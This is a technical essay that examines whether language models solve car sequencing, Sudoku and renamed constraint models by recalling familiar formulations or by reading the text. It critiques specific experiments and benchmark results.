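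A percentage contains less information than the pair p_o and q_o. "At most half" could mean one car in any two, two in any four, or half of the whole production run. With four cars, the first rule forbids AABB and the other two allow it. IBM's manual for its ILOG solver describes capacity as a ratio over any sequence of consecutive cars. *Automatic Feature Learning for Essence* (2024) starts from a percentage, 50%, but immediately translates it into at most one car in every two.

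The table shows how the two mistakes would affect the four-car example if a program applied the percentage to the whole run.

| Demand | Sunroof capacity | Accepted sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Two of each type | At most 1 in any 2 | 3 |
| Four in total | At most 1 in any 2 | 8 |
| Two of each type | At most 50% overall | 6 |
| Four in total | At most 50% overall | 11 |

An overall percentage doesn't depend on the order of the cars. That might be why the knapsack programs had no valid schedule, but the paper doesn't describe the programs in enough detail to confirm it.

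A program that uses a single number for the demand can still be correct. *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Neighborhood Selection in Local Search* (2026) defines the problem with a list of n individual cars and the options each one needs. A program that only rearranges the cars on such a list needs no separate demands, because the list already determines how many cars there are of each class. In the four-car example, it would find 12 valid orders of the individual cars, which are the same three sequences with identical cars exchanged. The knapsack programs seem to have had types but no such list, so Pellegrino and Mauro were probably right to mark them wrong. Anyone repeating the experiment should check whether a program has a list of individual cars before counting a single total as a failure.

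The version with the distractor adds little evidence about recall. It contains a request to "maximise the amount of items each knapsack can contain with respect to its size", and all three language models turned the task into a maximisation problem. Car sequencing has optimisation versions, but the one in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Neighborhood Selection in Local Search* minimises the number of violated capacity constraints.

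The request is much closer to the knapsack problem, in which someone chooses the most valuable set of items that fits within a limit. *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, a study by Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller of how presentation affects language models, is named after this problem, which is one of the best known in computer science. A human modeller could easily have read the sentence as an objective too. The company would then decide what goes with each knapsack, whereas in car sequencing the customers have already chosen the options.

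### Comparing the two texts

Pellegrino and Mauro quote the sentence about demand from each text and find the two very similar. They suggest the language models got the demand right for cars because they already knew the problem.

The car text starts with "A number of cars are to be produced", and the knapsack text with "A company must make a certain number of different knapsacks". Both sentences mention one unspecified number and give no number for each type. But the knapsack sentence is ambiguous because it includes "different" in the description of what is counted. If the number is forty, the company might have to make forty knapsacks of a few types, forty types of knapsack, or forty knapsacks with no two alike. The car text avoids this ambiguity by saying separately that "they are not identical".

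The rest of the car sentence describes the options as "variants on the basic model", so a reader can picture a product range in which the factory builds several cars to each specification. The knapsack sentence ends instead with "of different sizes and with different accessories". Cars in the original don't have sizes, and it is unclear whether size is just part of what defines a type of knapsack or affects how much work a station has to do.

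Pellegrino and Mauro's summary of car sequencing also includes a rule that some options are incompatible with each other. CSPLib's text has no such rule. If they wrote the knapsack version from their summary, it may have a constraint that the original lacks.

The researchers suspect that the language models failed to produce a schedule because the word "schedule" never appears in the knapsack texts, but it doesn't appear in CSPLib's description either. That description does include an assembly line, a warning that cars with the same option must not be "bunched together", and an instruction to arrange the cars "in a sequence". If the knapsack texts kept all of this, their wording can't easily explain why the models produced no schedule. If the texts lost the sequence along with the cars, the researchers had removed the central idea of the problem.

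The car and knapsack texts both contain the word "percentage", but the language models followed it literally only for knapsacks. Pellegrino and Mauro speculate that this is because most published formulations of car sequencing don't use percentages. If so, recall helped the models with the familiar story. But CSPLib's car text follows the percentage with an example, "at most 1 car in any 2", which gives the length of the block. A reader could get the correct constraint from that example without having seen the problem before, so the comparison is informative only if the knapsack text had an equivalent example.

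### Where the separate demands came from

The main text of CSPLib's description omits the demand for each class. After "A number of cars", it describes the stations and their capacities. The number of cars in each class appears only below the main text, in an explanation of the data file format.

Other writers have filled this gap by including the number of cars of each type. IBM's manual describes a manufacturer that makes a certain number of blue cars with leather seats, a certain number of green ones with sunroofs, and so on. Renker's slides, *Modeling the Car Sequencing Problem*, include the line "for each car type, there is a demand of cars". The University of Potsdam's *Instance Class CarSequencing* reproduces CSPLib's wording and adds a first constraint that the factory must produce the given number of cars for each class. Kjellerstrand's two programs and the Essence version each have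 an array or function for these numbers.

The paper doesn't specify whether the researchers gave the language models the data format or only the prose. If they were given only the prose, all three models correctly added a requirement that wasn't in the text, that each type must have its own demand. They could have inferred this, because without separate demands the factory in the four-car example could build BBBB and never use the sunroof station, which would make the capacity rule pointless. But the same reasoning applies to knapsacks, where none of the models followed it.

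The simplest explanation for the difference is that the language models recognised the car problem and used its standard formulation to supply the constraint missing from the text. They didn't recognise the knapsack problem, so they read its incomplete description literally and used only the single number it gave. The scoring then seems a rather odd measure of reasoning, because models got credit for adding a constraint that wasn't in the car text and lost credit for omitting the same constraint when it wasn't in the knapsack text.

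If the car prompt did include the data format, the language models could have read the separate demands there. How to interpret their failures would then depend on whether the knapsack prompt had a matching explanation. If it had none, the researchers removed a constraint when they changed the story, and the failures would not be evidence about recall. If it had one, all three models overlooked a clear statement in the unfamiliar story after using it correctly in the familiar one, which would be much stronger evidence that they depended on recall.

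The prose-only case seems more likely, because Pellegrino and Mauro present the two quoted sentences as the parts of the texts that refer to the demand. This supports their view that the language models already knew car sequencing. It gives weaker support to their broader conclusion that the models failed to recognise the same structure behind a different story, because the retold version did not contain all of that structure.

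The word "knapsack" could also have prompted recall of the wrong problem. This might explain the missing schedules, since packing order doesn't matter in the textbook knapsack problem. It doesn't explain the merged demands, because that problem has no production target.

The prompts in Song and Cohen's paraphrasing experiment left less room for such gaps. Each had a problem description, a separate explanation of the input data taken from CSPLib's parameter files, and a specification of the required output. The paraphrases changed only the description. Even if a paraphrase had blurred the demands in car sequencing, the language model would still have had the explanation of the data and the instruction to return a sequence. This may partly explain why scores fell only a little, along with the familiar stories and the chance to repair faulty programs.

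### Rewordings that would separate the explanations

The most useful experiment would vary the story and the demand independently. It needs four texts, two about cars and two about knapsacks. One text in each pair states the demand, in a sentence such as "The company has orders for a given number of each type". The table shows what a language model would be expected to write under each of three hypotheses.

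| Text | Recall fills gaps in the text | Recall is needed even when the text is complete | No recall, only a literal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, only a total | Separate demands | Separate demands | One total |
| Cars, number for each type | Separate demands | Separate demands | Separate demands |
| Knapsacks, only a total | One total | One total | One total |
| Knapsacks, number for each type | Separate demands | One total | Separate demands |

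The last row matters most because adding one sentence to complete the knapsack story would show whether the language models can handle it. Each text would need many runs.

A second experiment could replace only the nouns in CSPLib's text. Lamps would be a better choice than knapsacks, because no famous problem is named after them. The new version would keep the phrase "not identical", the ban on bunching and the example of one in any two. If language models wrote separate demands for cars but not for lamps, differences in grammar or missing details couldn't be the cause.

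Another useful test would keep the cars but change the rules so that the standard formulation is wrong. The text could say that the factory must build four cars but can choose how many have sunroofs. The correct program for the small example would then accept eight sequences, and a language model that still required two of each kind would be following something other than the text. Similarly, if the sunroof station could handle at most half of the day's cars in any order, all six arrangements would be valid. A program that still limited every pair of neighbours would suggest that the model had used a stored formulation.

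None of these tests shows whether language models would give each type its own demand in a completely new problem. If they usually would, their success with the cars doesn't require recall. Voboril and Szeider (2026) used new problems as a control in *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents*, which tests AI agents on speeding up existing constraint models. They designed three problems so that the agents couldn't reproduce alternative models from their training data. One involves charging a fleet of electric vehicles overnight, with a fixed number of chargers of each type. Testing demand this way would require a new sequencing problem with a description as vague as CSPLib's. *Generating Streamlining Constraints with Large Language Models (Abstract Reprint)* (2026) compares results on disguised and obfuscated problems, but starts from finished MiniZinc programs, so it doesn't test how a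 language model reads a description.

Voboril and Szeider's program check would also save some of the manual scoring. They take a solution from the new program, fix those values in the original constraint model, and use a solver to test whether the result is still feasible. BBBB would fail this check. However, a program with one overall demand would pass if it happened to return ABAB. For a small instance, it is safer to have the solver list every solution and see whether there are three or eight.

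The programs for the original car problem, which Pellegrino and Mauro have put online with their prompts, may already contain some evidence. The two basic families of constraints prove little, because every correct program needs them in some form, but Kjellerstrand's MiniZinc program also has two less predictable features.

One is an extra family of constraints that helps the solver without changing the solutions. In the four-car example, the last two slots can hold at most one sunroof, so the first two must hold at least one. An expert might add these constraints independently. The other is a variable, z, a weighted sum of the classes in the first few slots, which the program prints but the problem doesn't need. If a language model included z in its own program, it almost certainly copied it. The absence of z would be weaker evidence against copying, because the model could have learned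 the formulation from any of the other published versions.

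## Sudoku as a modelling task and as a puzzle to solve

Sudoku appears in newspapers all over the world and, outside constraint programming, is much better known than car sequencing. The training data of any large language model almost certainly includes the rules, programs that solve the puzzle and many finished grids. Researchers have tested language models on both modelling Sudoku and solving it directly. Memorisation can help much more with modelling, because one program solves every Sudoku, whereas each new puzzle has its own answer.

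### One program for every puzzle

A Sudoku grid has 81 cells, and every row, column and 3×3 box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. The standard constraint model has one variable per cell and one `all_different` constraint for each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, which makes 27 constraints:

```
include "globals.mzn";
array[1..9, 1..9] of var 1..9: x;
constraint forall(r in 1..9)(all_different([x[r,c] | c in 1..9]));
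constraint forall(c in 1..9)(all_different([x[r,c] | r in 1..9]));
constraint forall(a, b in 0..2)(
    all_different([x[3*a+i, 3*b+j] | i, j in 1..3]));
solve satisfy;
```

The modeller adds a puzzle's printed digits as extra constraints, such as `x[1,1] = 5`. Without the global constraint, the modeller would need 810 pairwise inequalities, because each of the 81 cells shares a row, column or box with 20 others.

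The rules of Sudoku leave a modeller so little choice that a close match with a published program is hardly evidence of copying. Pellegrino and Mauro note that `all_different` was the only global constraint their three language models used consistently. They take this as a sign that the models relied on familiar templates, but an expert would also use `all_different` for Sudoku.

### The queens retelling

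In their retelling of Sudoku, Pellegrino and Mauro replaced the digits with queens on a 9×9 chessboard. The queens wear different garments, and a queen can attack only queens wearing the same garment. Claude 4, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 all handled this version. Their programs differed from the ones they had written for ordinary Sudoku only in the variable names. GPT-4's output explicitly identified the game as a variation of Sudoku.

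The sentences that the paper quotes from the retelling don't describe Sudoku, however. In them, the player must place "n queens with different garments", where n is 9. Taken literally, this means nine queens, no two dressed alike, so none can attack another and any placement will do. Sudoku needs 81 queens, nine in each garment. The quoted sentences also omit the 3×3 boxes and the lines along which the queens attack. A reader can't assume the usual chess moves, because the sentences describe the game's rules as different from those of chess.

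These details change the number of valid ways to fill a 4×4 board with four garments and 2×2 boxes. Under the Sudoku rules there are 288. If queens attack only along rows and columns, and the boxes play no part, there are 576. If they also attack diagonally, as in chess, there are none, because each garment would need four queens that don't attack each other, and the only two such placements leave the corners empty.

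The differences are far larger on the full-size board. Only about one in 828,000 of the grids that satisfy the row and column rules also satisfies the box rule. With diagonal attacks, filling the board takes ten garments, so nine are again too few.

The missing rules may well be elsewhere in the prompt, since the paper quotes only part of it. If so, the language models had a description of a 9×9 grid with nine symbols and nine 3×3 boxes, which is easily recognised as Sudoku. If not, all three models wrote constraints for boxes that were not in the prompt, and they must have got them from memory, as they may have done with the separate demands in car sequencing.

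Pellegrino and Mauro argue that a correct program after a change of context suggests a higher level of reasoning, but this inference is weak for Sudoku. If the prompt was complete, the language models most likely succeeded by recognising the puzzle and renaming the parts, while success with an incomplete prompt would be some of the best evidence of recall in the study.

### What the word "maximise" changes

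The version with a distractor asks the player to "maximise the number of queens garments on the board" while avoiding attacks. All three language models now wrote an optimisation program, and Pellegrino and Mauro marked all three incorrect. In their view, the rest of the description implied that the queens could fill the board without conflict, which left nothing to optimise.

But an optimisation program can still describe Sudoku, with the same solutions as the original, if every valid full grid gets the highest score and no other board does. This depends on what the program counts and whether it allows empty cells. The table shows how many boards get the highest score in each of four programs for an empty 4×4 Sudoku. All four include the row, column and box rules.

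| Cells | Objective | Best boards |
|---|---|---|
| All filled | None | 288 |
| All filled | Most garments | 288 |
| May be empty | Most queens | 288 |
| May be empty | Most garments | More than 43,680 |

When every cell has a queen, each row already contains all the garments, so every valid board gets the same score and the objective has no effect. When cells may be empty and the score is the number of queens, a full board scores highest, and every full board is a valid Sudoku grid.

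The program in the last row is wrong because four queens in four different garments achieve the highest possible score wherever they stand, even if the other twelve cells are empty. There are 16 × 15 × 14 × 13 = 43,680 such boards, not counting those with more queens. A program that didn't limit the number of garments would also be wrong, because it could give every queen a different garment.

The two programs also differ when a misprinted digit makes a puzzle impossible. The ordinary program then reports that there is no solution, while the program that counts queens returns a partly filled grid. They agree on any puzzle that has a solution.

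The paper doesn't specify what the three programs maximised or whether they allowed empty cells, so they may have been harmless or badly wrong. The programs are online, so anyone could check by adapting them to a 4×4 board and having a solver list the best boards. The wording of the full prompt also matters, because a reader could reasonably think that the queens attack diagonally. Under that reading no full board exists, and it is sensible to take the request as asking for as many queens as possible.

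As with the other distractors, recall of the standard formulation doesn't explain the failure, because a copied Sudoku program would have ended with `solve satisfy`.

### Why stored answers don't work on fresh grids

In direct solving, a language model can't get far by remembering finished grids, because there are 6,670,903,752,021,072,936,960 of them. Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025) cite this figure when describing their puzzle generator in *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*. Stored as plain text, the grids would fill about 540 billion one-terabyte disks. If a model had memorised a trillion grids, the chance that a randomly drawn grid was among them would be about one in 6.7 billion.

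Many of these grids are disguised copies of each other, though. Take this 4×4 example:

```
1 2 | 3 4
3 4 | 1 2
----+----
2 1 | 4 3
4 3 | 2 1
```

Exchanging all the 1s and 4s gives another valid grid. So does swapping the top two rows, because they are in the same band, a set of rows that pass through the same boxes. Swapping the second and third rows doesn't work, because the top left box would then contain 1, 2, 2 and 1. Other permitted changes are swapping whole bands, making the equivalent column swaps, and rotating or reflecting the grid. Applying a permitted change to an unfinished puzzle changes its solution in the same way.

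For a 9×9 grid there are 362,880 ways to relabel the digits and 3,359,232 ways to rearrange the cells, or about 1.2 trillion combinations. Dividing the number of grids by this figure leaves roughly 5.5 billion families of equivalent grids. One grid from each family would fit on a single disk, so the number of grids doesn't quite rule out memorisation. But a hard puzzle may show only about 25 of the 81 digits, and finding the right family and transformation from those would take more work than solving the puzzle.

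Like obfuscation, these transformations are mechanical, so nobody has to judge whether the new version is equivalent. A researcher could test for stored answers by relabelling the digits in well-known published puzzles and comparing scores on the original and relabelled versions. None of the tests of language models below includes this comparison, although several use fixed sets of puzzles that have been public for some time.

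Small grids need more caution. All 288 valid 4×4 grids together contain only 4,608 digits, so a language model could easily have memorised them.

For a new 9×9 puzzle, a language model can usefully recall only solving techniques. If only one cell in a row can still take a 7, the 7 goes there. If a cell has only one possible digit left, the solver writes it in. When neither rule applies, the solver can guess a digit and undo the guess if it leads to a contradiction.

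Giannoulis and colleagues taught these steps to a small network with the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model. They trained it on written-out solutions of random puzzles, including wrong guesses and backtracking, and used each puzzle only once. The network reached 99% accuracy on new random puzzles, so it must have learned a procedure that works across grids, although the researchers had supplied that procedure. These puzzles are fairly easy, since the simple rules and a single well-chosen guess are enough to solve about 99.8% of them.

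### Early scores

Off-the-shelf language models did much worse at first. Giannoulis and colleagues gave random 9×9 puzzles to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, and none of the five solved any. The last three were reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. They averaged four to nine minutes per puzzle but couldn't go back and correct a wrong inference.

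OpenAI's o1-preview solved a smaller share of Sudoku puzzles on larger grids. In *LR^2Bench* (2025), it solved every 4×4 puzzle but none of the 9×9 puzzles, including the easy ones. In *Explaining Puzzle Solutions in Natural Language* (2025), it solved 59 of 100 puzzles on 6×6 grids. A larger grid has essentially the same rules but requires many more steps without a mistake, so ignorance of the rules probably didn't cause these failures. Memorised grids could explain the perfect 4×4 score, but they are a less plausible explanation for the 6×6 score, because there are more than 28 million valid 6×6 grids.

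o1-preview explained its 6×6 solutions poorly, which might suggest that it hadn't worked them out. But someone who solves a puzzle by trial and error may also struggle to explain the solution helpfully afterwards.

These results are now history. They describe what language models could do in 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have overtaken them.

### Puzzles with new rules

Researchers at the Japanese company Sakana AI built *Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku and colleagues, 2025) to make technique harder to recall as well. It has 100 puzzles, of which 15 are 4×4, 15 are 6×6 and 70 are 9×9. Twenty are difficult ordinary Sudokus from Nikoli, the company that popularised the puzzle in the 1980s. Most of the others are variants with extra rules. For example, digits may have to increase along a line, or add up to the digit in a circle. The hosts of *Cracking the Cryptic*, a YouTube channel about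 such puzzles, chose fifty of the 9×9 puzzles.

Puzzle setters combine rules so that the solver needs a particular insight to get started. One puzzle, *Ascension*, begins with an empty grid. An arrow rule and a ban on equal digits a knight's move apart together force the digits in a chain of cells to increase, which lets the solver place a 6. An expert found this insight in about four and a half minutes and finished the puzzle in 35. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the rules correctly but soon resorted to guessing and failed.

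*Ascension* makes the benchmark more interesting than a collection of odd rules because both of its rules are common in Sudoku variants and only their interaction is new. A language model could know each rule from hundreds of other puzzles and still have no ready-made method for this one.

Seely and colleagues gave the puzzles to 13 language models as text, so that errors in reading images wouldn't affect the results. When each model had to give the full solution in one response, o3-mini solved the most puzzles, with 14, of which eleven were 4×4, one was 6×6 and two were 9×9. None of the other twelve models solved a 9×9 puzzle. The researchers also ran a step-by-step version, in which the model places at least one digit per turn and the attempt ends at the first mistake. In this version, Gemini 2.5 Pro placed an average of 1.8 correct digits on the 9×9 grids before making a mistake.

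Sakana AI (2025) describes a typical failure in which the language model places digits that each look consistent with their surroundings, then runs into a contradiction near the end. It may present the nearly complete grid anyway, or conclude that the puzzle has no solution and tell the user that information is missing.

Seely and colleagues say that memorising the variants is infeasible. That was reasonable for the language models they tested, which mostly failed, but it becomes less certain over time because the 100 puzzles are public and never change. Sakana AI also released more than 2,000 hours of transcribed solving from the YouTube channel for developers to train AI systems on. A later language model might do better because it reasons better, because it has learned from those transcripts, or because it has seen some of the answers. Testing on freshly generated puzzles would rule out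 the last explanation.

### Scores in 2026

The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter on AI benchmarks, reported that by March 2026 GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting led the step-by-step version of Sudoku-Bench, solving 25.7% of the 9×9 puzzles (18 of 70). In the original study, no language model with a complete result had solved any of them.

*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026), from the same month, tested 51 language models on 300 logic puzzles of 20 kinds, including Sudoku. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting solved 20.2% of them in a single response. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reports that it also had the top score in the Sudoku category, 20.0%. If Waugh divided the puzzles evenly among the 20 kinds, that is only three of 15 Sudokus.

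Waugh's results for different reasoning settings are more informative about recall. GPT-5.2 did 81 times better at the highest setting than with no reasoning. A model that had memorised the answers could write them down immediately, so nearly all of GPT-5.2's successes must have depended on work done after it received the puzzle. The comparison can't show whether this work followed remembered techniques.

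Language models also did much better in a second mode, where they could check the board against the rules over many turns. GPT-5.2 rose from 20.2% to 56.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.3% to 30.0%. A rule checker doesn't supply answers, so much of the earlier failure must have come from errors that the models could fix once the checker flagged them.

The newest scores are for Sudoku-Extreme, a large public set of very hard 9×9 puzzles with ordinary rules. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 solved none of 200 puzzles without tools. In October, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved between 44% and 68% of 50 puzzles. With only 50 puzzles, each of these scores could easily be off by ten points, but the improvement over April is far too large to be due to chance.

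The cause is less clear. Sudoku-Extreme has 3.8 million training puzzles and 422,786 test puzzles, and a developer could have trained a language model on them. Training on that scale would probably improve the model's technique more than it would lead it to memorise answers, but checking this would require relabelled copies of the test puzzles.

Davis and colleagues also tested current language models on Snowflake Sudoku, whose grid consists of hexagons, each divided into six triangular cells. The digits 1 to 6 must each appear once in every hexagon and once in the six cells around every point where three hexagons meet. A computer generated a new random layout for each puzzle, so a solver had to work out each time which cells belonged together. The models solved 96% to 100% of these puzzles.

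The snowflakes are much easier than Sudoku-Extreme, but solving them takes more than the two simplest techniques. A model can't solve them by recalling stored grids or by following a procedure tied to the usual nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. Of all the Sudoku results, this is the best evidence that current language models can apply rules to an unfamiliar layout. It doesn't show reasoning about an entirely new type of problem, because the central rule, that the cells in a group must all differ, is the same as in ordinary Sudoku.

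### Adding a solver

Some researchers have combined the two tasks by asking a language model to write down the rules of a Sudoku variant and passing the result to a solver. *Constraint Satisfaction on SudokuBench*, a table on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, compares five language models with and without a solver's help. The models wrote the rules in answer set programming, which, like MiniZinc, leaves the search to a solver.

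| Language model | Alone | With a solver |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 8.3% | 70.0% |
| o4-mini | 15.0% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.3% | 65.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.0% | 21.7% |

The puzzles appear to be those of Sudoku-Bench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 11% on its own. Four of the five language models gained more than 50 percentage points, so they could formalise the rules of most puzzles they couldn't solve directly. Their low scores in direct solving therefore came mainly from trouble with the search.

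Recall of the standard Sudoku program can't fully explain the scores with a solver either, because that program covers only the rows, columns and boxes. Each variant adds rules that the language model has to take from the text. Many of these rules are common in published variants, so the model may remember how to express each one, but it still has to choose the right ones and connect them to the right cells. A correct program for a variant is therefore better evidence of careful reading than a correct program for ordinary Sudoku.

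These language models are all at least a year old. The late-2026 scores on Sudoku-Extreme were achieved without tools. Allowing a solver would make the test almost meaningless, because one remembered program can solve all 422,786 puzzles.

### Small networks trained only on Sudoku

A separate line of research trains small neural networks only on puzzles and their solutions. Two well-known examples are the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, with 27 million parameters, and the even smaller Tiny Recursive Model. Both improve their answer by passing the puzzle through the same layers repeatedly. The training data doesn't state the rules, so the models have to learn them from the completed grids.

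In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) ran the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on nine copies of each test puzzle with the digits relabelled, translated the answers back and took a majority vote. Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 55.0% to 73.2%. The network's answers evidently depended on how the digits were labelled, because a procedure that treated all digits alike would have produced the same answer for every copy, and the vote would have changed nothing.

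Ren and Liu conclude that the network is guessing more than reasoning. The relabelling result alone doesn't establish this, because a solver that knows the rules but searches by trial and error can also benefit from several different starts. Stronger evidence is that the network sometimes failed on a grid with a single empty cell, where anyone who knows the rules only has to look for the missing digit. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data fixed these failures, so the network had apparently learned to handle the hard puzzles it was trained on without learning the simple rule behind them.

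Davis and colleagues observed memorisation more directly in their own small network. After training on 1,000 puzzles without transformed copies, it solved only 31.6% of the test puzzles when these were also left untransformed, which the researchers attribute to memorisation of the training puzzles. It solved 96.5% when they applied random transformations during the test. The same network solved 99.994% after training on 3.8 million different puzzles, again without transformed copies. How much a network memorises therefore depends heavily on how varied its training data is.

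The hardest test of rule learning was a change of grid size. Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models*, trained the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model on 9×9 puzzles, then tested them on 288 4×4 puzzles. Neither model solved any of the 4×4 puzzles, although they had solved 64% and 72%, respectively, of the much harder 9×9 puzzles. Freinschlag and colleagues infer that neither had learned the rules of Sudoku.

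The 9×9 examples contained enough information for a network to learn to solve 4×4 puzzles, even though the smaller grids have 2×2 boxes. The researchers also built a network that treats all digits as interchangeable by design. It trained on the same 9×9 puzzles and solved 95% of the 4×4 ones. The two older networks had therefore failed to extract information that was in the examples.

These experiments show that a network can solve most hard puzzles of one kind without having learned the rules in a way that transfers to an easier kind. High accuracy on familiar puzzles is therefore weak evidence of rule learning in any system. The experiments don't show that language models have the same weakness, because a language model has also read the rules in words, explanations of techniques and programs for grids of several sizes. The one language model in the comparison, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, showed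 the opposite pattern, solving every 4×4 puzzle but only 22% of the 9×9 puzzles, as one would expect from a system that knows the rules but makes mistakes in long calculations.

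## Constraint models and logic formulas with their names changed

A script can rename everything in a MiniZinc program or a logic formula, just as it can relabel the digits of a Sudoku, so the new version is certain to be equivalent. The reason a language model does worse after such a change is still hard to identify, because names do more than reveal which famous problem a text is about.

### Extra constraints that speed up a search

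*Generating Streamlining Constraints with Large Language Models* (Voboril, Peruvemba Ramaswamy and Szeider, 2024) describes StreamLLM, a system that uses language models to generate extra constraints for a finished constraint model, meant to help the solver find a solution sooner. These constraints, called streamliners, confine the search to a small, promising part of the possibilities and may exclude valid solutions, sometimes all of them.

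On the assembly line with two sunroof cars (A) and two others (B), the only valid orders are ABAB, ABBA and BABA. A modeller could add a rule that the first and last cars must be the same type. This leaves only ABBA, so the solver has less to search. But on a line with one car of each type, the same rule excludes both valid orders, and the solver would wrongly report that there is no solution.

Symmetry-breaking constraints are safe, and so are implied constraints, which follow from the existing ones and remove no solutions. Voboril and colleagues call all three kinds streamliners because it is often hard to tell which kind a generated constraint is.

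If a language model relied on recall in this task, it would reproduce constraints that experts have already published for the problem.

### How StreamLLM works

The user gives StreamLLM a MiniZinc program and 15 small instances, each of which takes the solver one to ten seconds. The language model reads the program and proposes five constraints. StreamLLM adds each one separately to the program and runs the solver on the small instances, stopping each run if it takes longer than it did without the constraint. It discards any candidate that causes an error or is too slow on every instance, then asks the model for five more. After ten minutes, it picks the three constraints that together save the most time.

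For a large instance, four copies of the solver run side by side, one with the original program and one with each of the chosen constraints. They all stop as soon as one finds a solution. A constraint that excludes every solution does little harm, because the original program is still running.

Voboril and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on seven problems: car sequencing, social golfers, vessel loading, carpet cutting, hypergraph colouring, the design of balanced experiments, and a patience game called Black Hole. Each problem had at least 50 test instances that took the solver between ten minutes and two hours without help.

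For car sequencing, social golfers and hypergraph colouring, some runs cut the solving time by 98% or more. The improvement was only moderate for experiment design, the one problem whose program already broke symmetries.

### Golfers, zoo animals and id8

The researchers then repeated the test with a context swap and with obfuscation. In the context swap, the social golfers problem became "Zoo Habitat Rotation", with animals for golfers, habitats for groups and seasons for weeks. The program also got a comment explaining the new story. In the obfuscated version, the names became arbitrary ones such as `id8` and `id12`, and all comments disappeared. The line that declares the main variables could look like this in the three versions:

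```
array[Golfer, Week]    of var Group:    assign;
array[Animal, Season]  of var Habitat:  assign;
array[id8, id12]       of var id5:      id3;
```

On average, GPT-4o's constraints saved slightly more time after the context swap than on the original problems, and Claude's saved slightly less. The main experiment had only two runs per setting, so such small differences mean little. Average savings were lowest under obfuscation.

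Voboril and colleagues take the results on the swapped problems as a sign that the language models don't merely copy published streamliners. The comparison with obfuscation strengthens their case, because if the words "golfer" and "week" had cued a stored constraint, replacing them with "animal" and "season" should have hurt performance about as much as replacing them with `id8` and `id12`.

However, the swapped version had a new comment explaining the problem in plain English, whereas the researchers had stripped what they considered excessive documentation from the original programs. This explanation may have made up for some loss of recall. The obfuscated version had different names from the original and lacked its comments, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed to the drop.

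The zoo comment also has a small flaw. It mentions maximising the number of seasons, although the researchers tested only tasks without an objective. This doesn't change which answers are correct here, because the program still determines which solutions are valid, but it could in a modelling test.

A language model may also recognise the social golfers problem in the zoo version, since the comment still describes its defining constraints: groups of a fixed size in which no pair meets twice. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) suggests that some newer models can recognise a problem without a comment. Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on planning problems in which every symbol had been replaced, and it frequently identified the original problem from its structure, for example Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Good results under new names therefore don't rule out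 recall triggered by structure.

### A problem with no published program

Voboril and colleagues included hypergraph colouring as a further check on memorisation because they knew of no existing constraint model for it. Unlike in ordinary graph colouring, a link can join three or more points, and the points it joins must not all have the same colour. This version also limits the difference in size between the largest and smallest colour groups.

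The constraint responsible for most of the 98% reduction is a rather ordinary one, that the sizes of the colour groups add up to the total number of points. It gave the fastest program on 98% of the test instances. The reduction may therefore be weaker evidence against recall than it seems, even though there was no published program to copy.

The extra constraint is obviously true, but it still helps the solver. Suppose six points are divided into three colour groups whose sizes may differ by at most one. If one group has three points, the other two need at least two each, which makes at least seven in total. With the extra constraint, the solver can reject a group of three immediately. Without it, the solver may try many ways of filling the other groups before it runs out of points.

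Spracklen (2026), in *Streamlined Constraint Reasoning via CNN Pattern Recognition on Enumerated Solutions*, points out that gains like this may come from restoring constraints that an experienced modeller would have included from the start. Spracklen, who has developed competing systems, added two standard constraints to the hypergraph program, one of them the same rule about group sizes. The median solving time fell from the 30-minute limit to 0.2 seconds.

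Something similar may have happened with the social golfers problem. Before the test, Voboril and colleagues had removed redundant and symmetry-breaking constraints from the program. One of the three winning constraints assigns the golfers to groups in numerical order in the first week, and Spracklen lists this constraint among the standard additions. The language model may therefore have restored a constraint that published programs normally contain. However, this constraint was the fastest option on only 2% of the instances, so it contributed little.

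If no program for hypergraph colouring had been published, the language model can't have copied one. But it could have learned from other programs to add up group sizes, which is useful in many problems that divide things into groups. The result is therefore evidence against recall of a stored formulation, but it doesn't show how much the model relied on familiar techniques.

### What the testing hides

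The winning constraint for car sequencing is just as simple, requiring the number of cars with each option to match the number customers ordered. In the four-car example, exactly two slots must hold cars with a sunroof. The constraint already follows from the demand for each class, but stating it separately gave the fastest program on 84% of the test instances.

A language model copying Kjellerstrand's published program might be expected to produce the program's more elaborate constraints on how many sunroofs must appear by each point along the line. Perhaps it did, and they performed worse than the simpler constraint on the small instances. The paper lists only the constraints that performed best, so it is difficult to judge what the model remembered.

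A poor guess can also perform well in tests. In Black Hole, the player must play all 52 cards, each one rank above or below the card before. The most useful constraint for this game required the 26th card played to be card number 26, which has no obvious basis in the rules. This constraint was the fastest option in 60% of the test instances but excluded every solution in 32%. Of the 21 winning constraints for the seven problems, only ten left at least one solution in every test instance.

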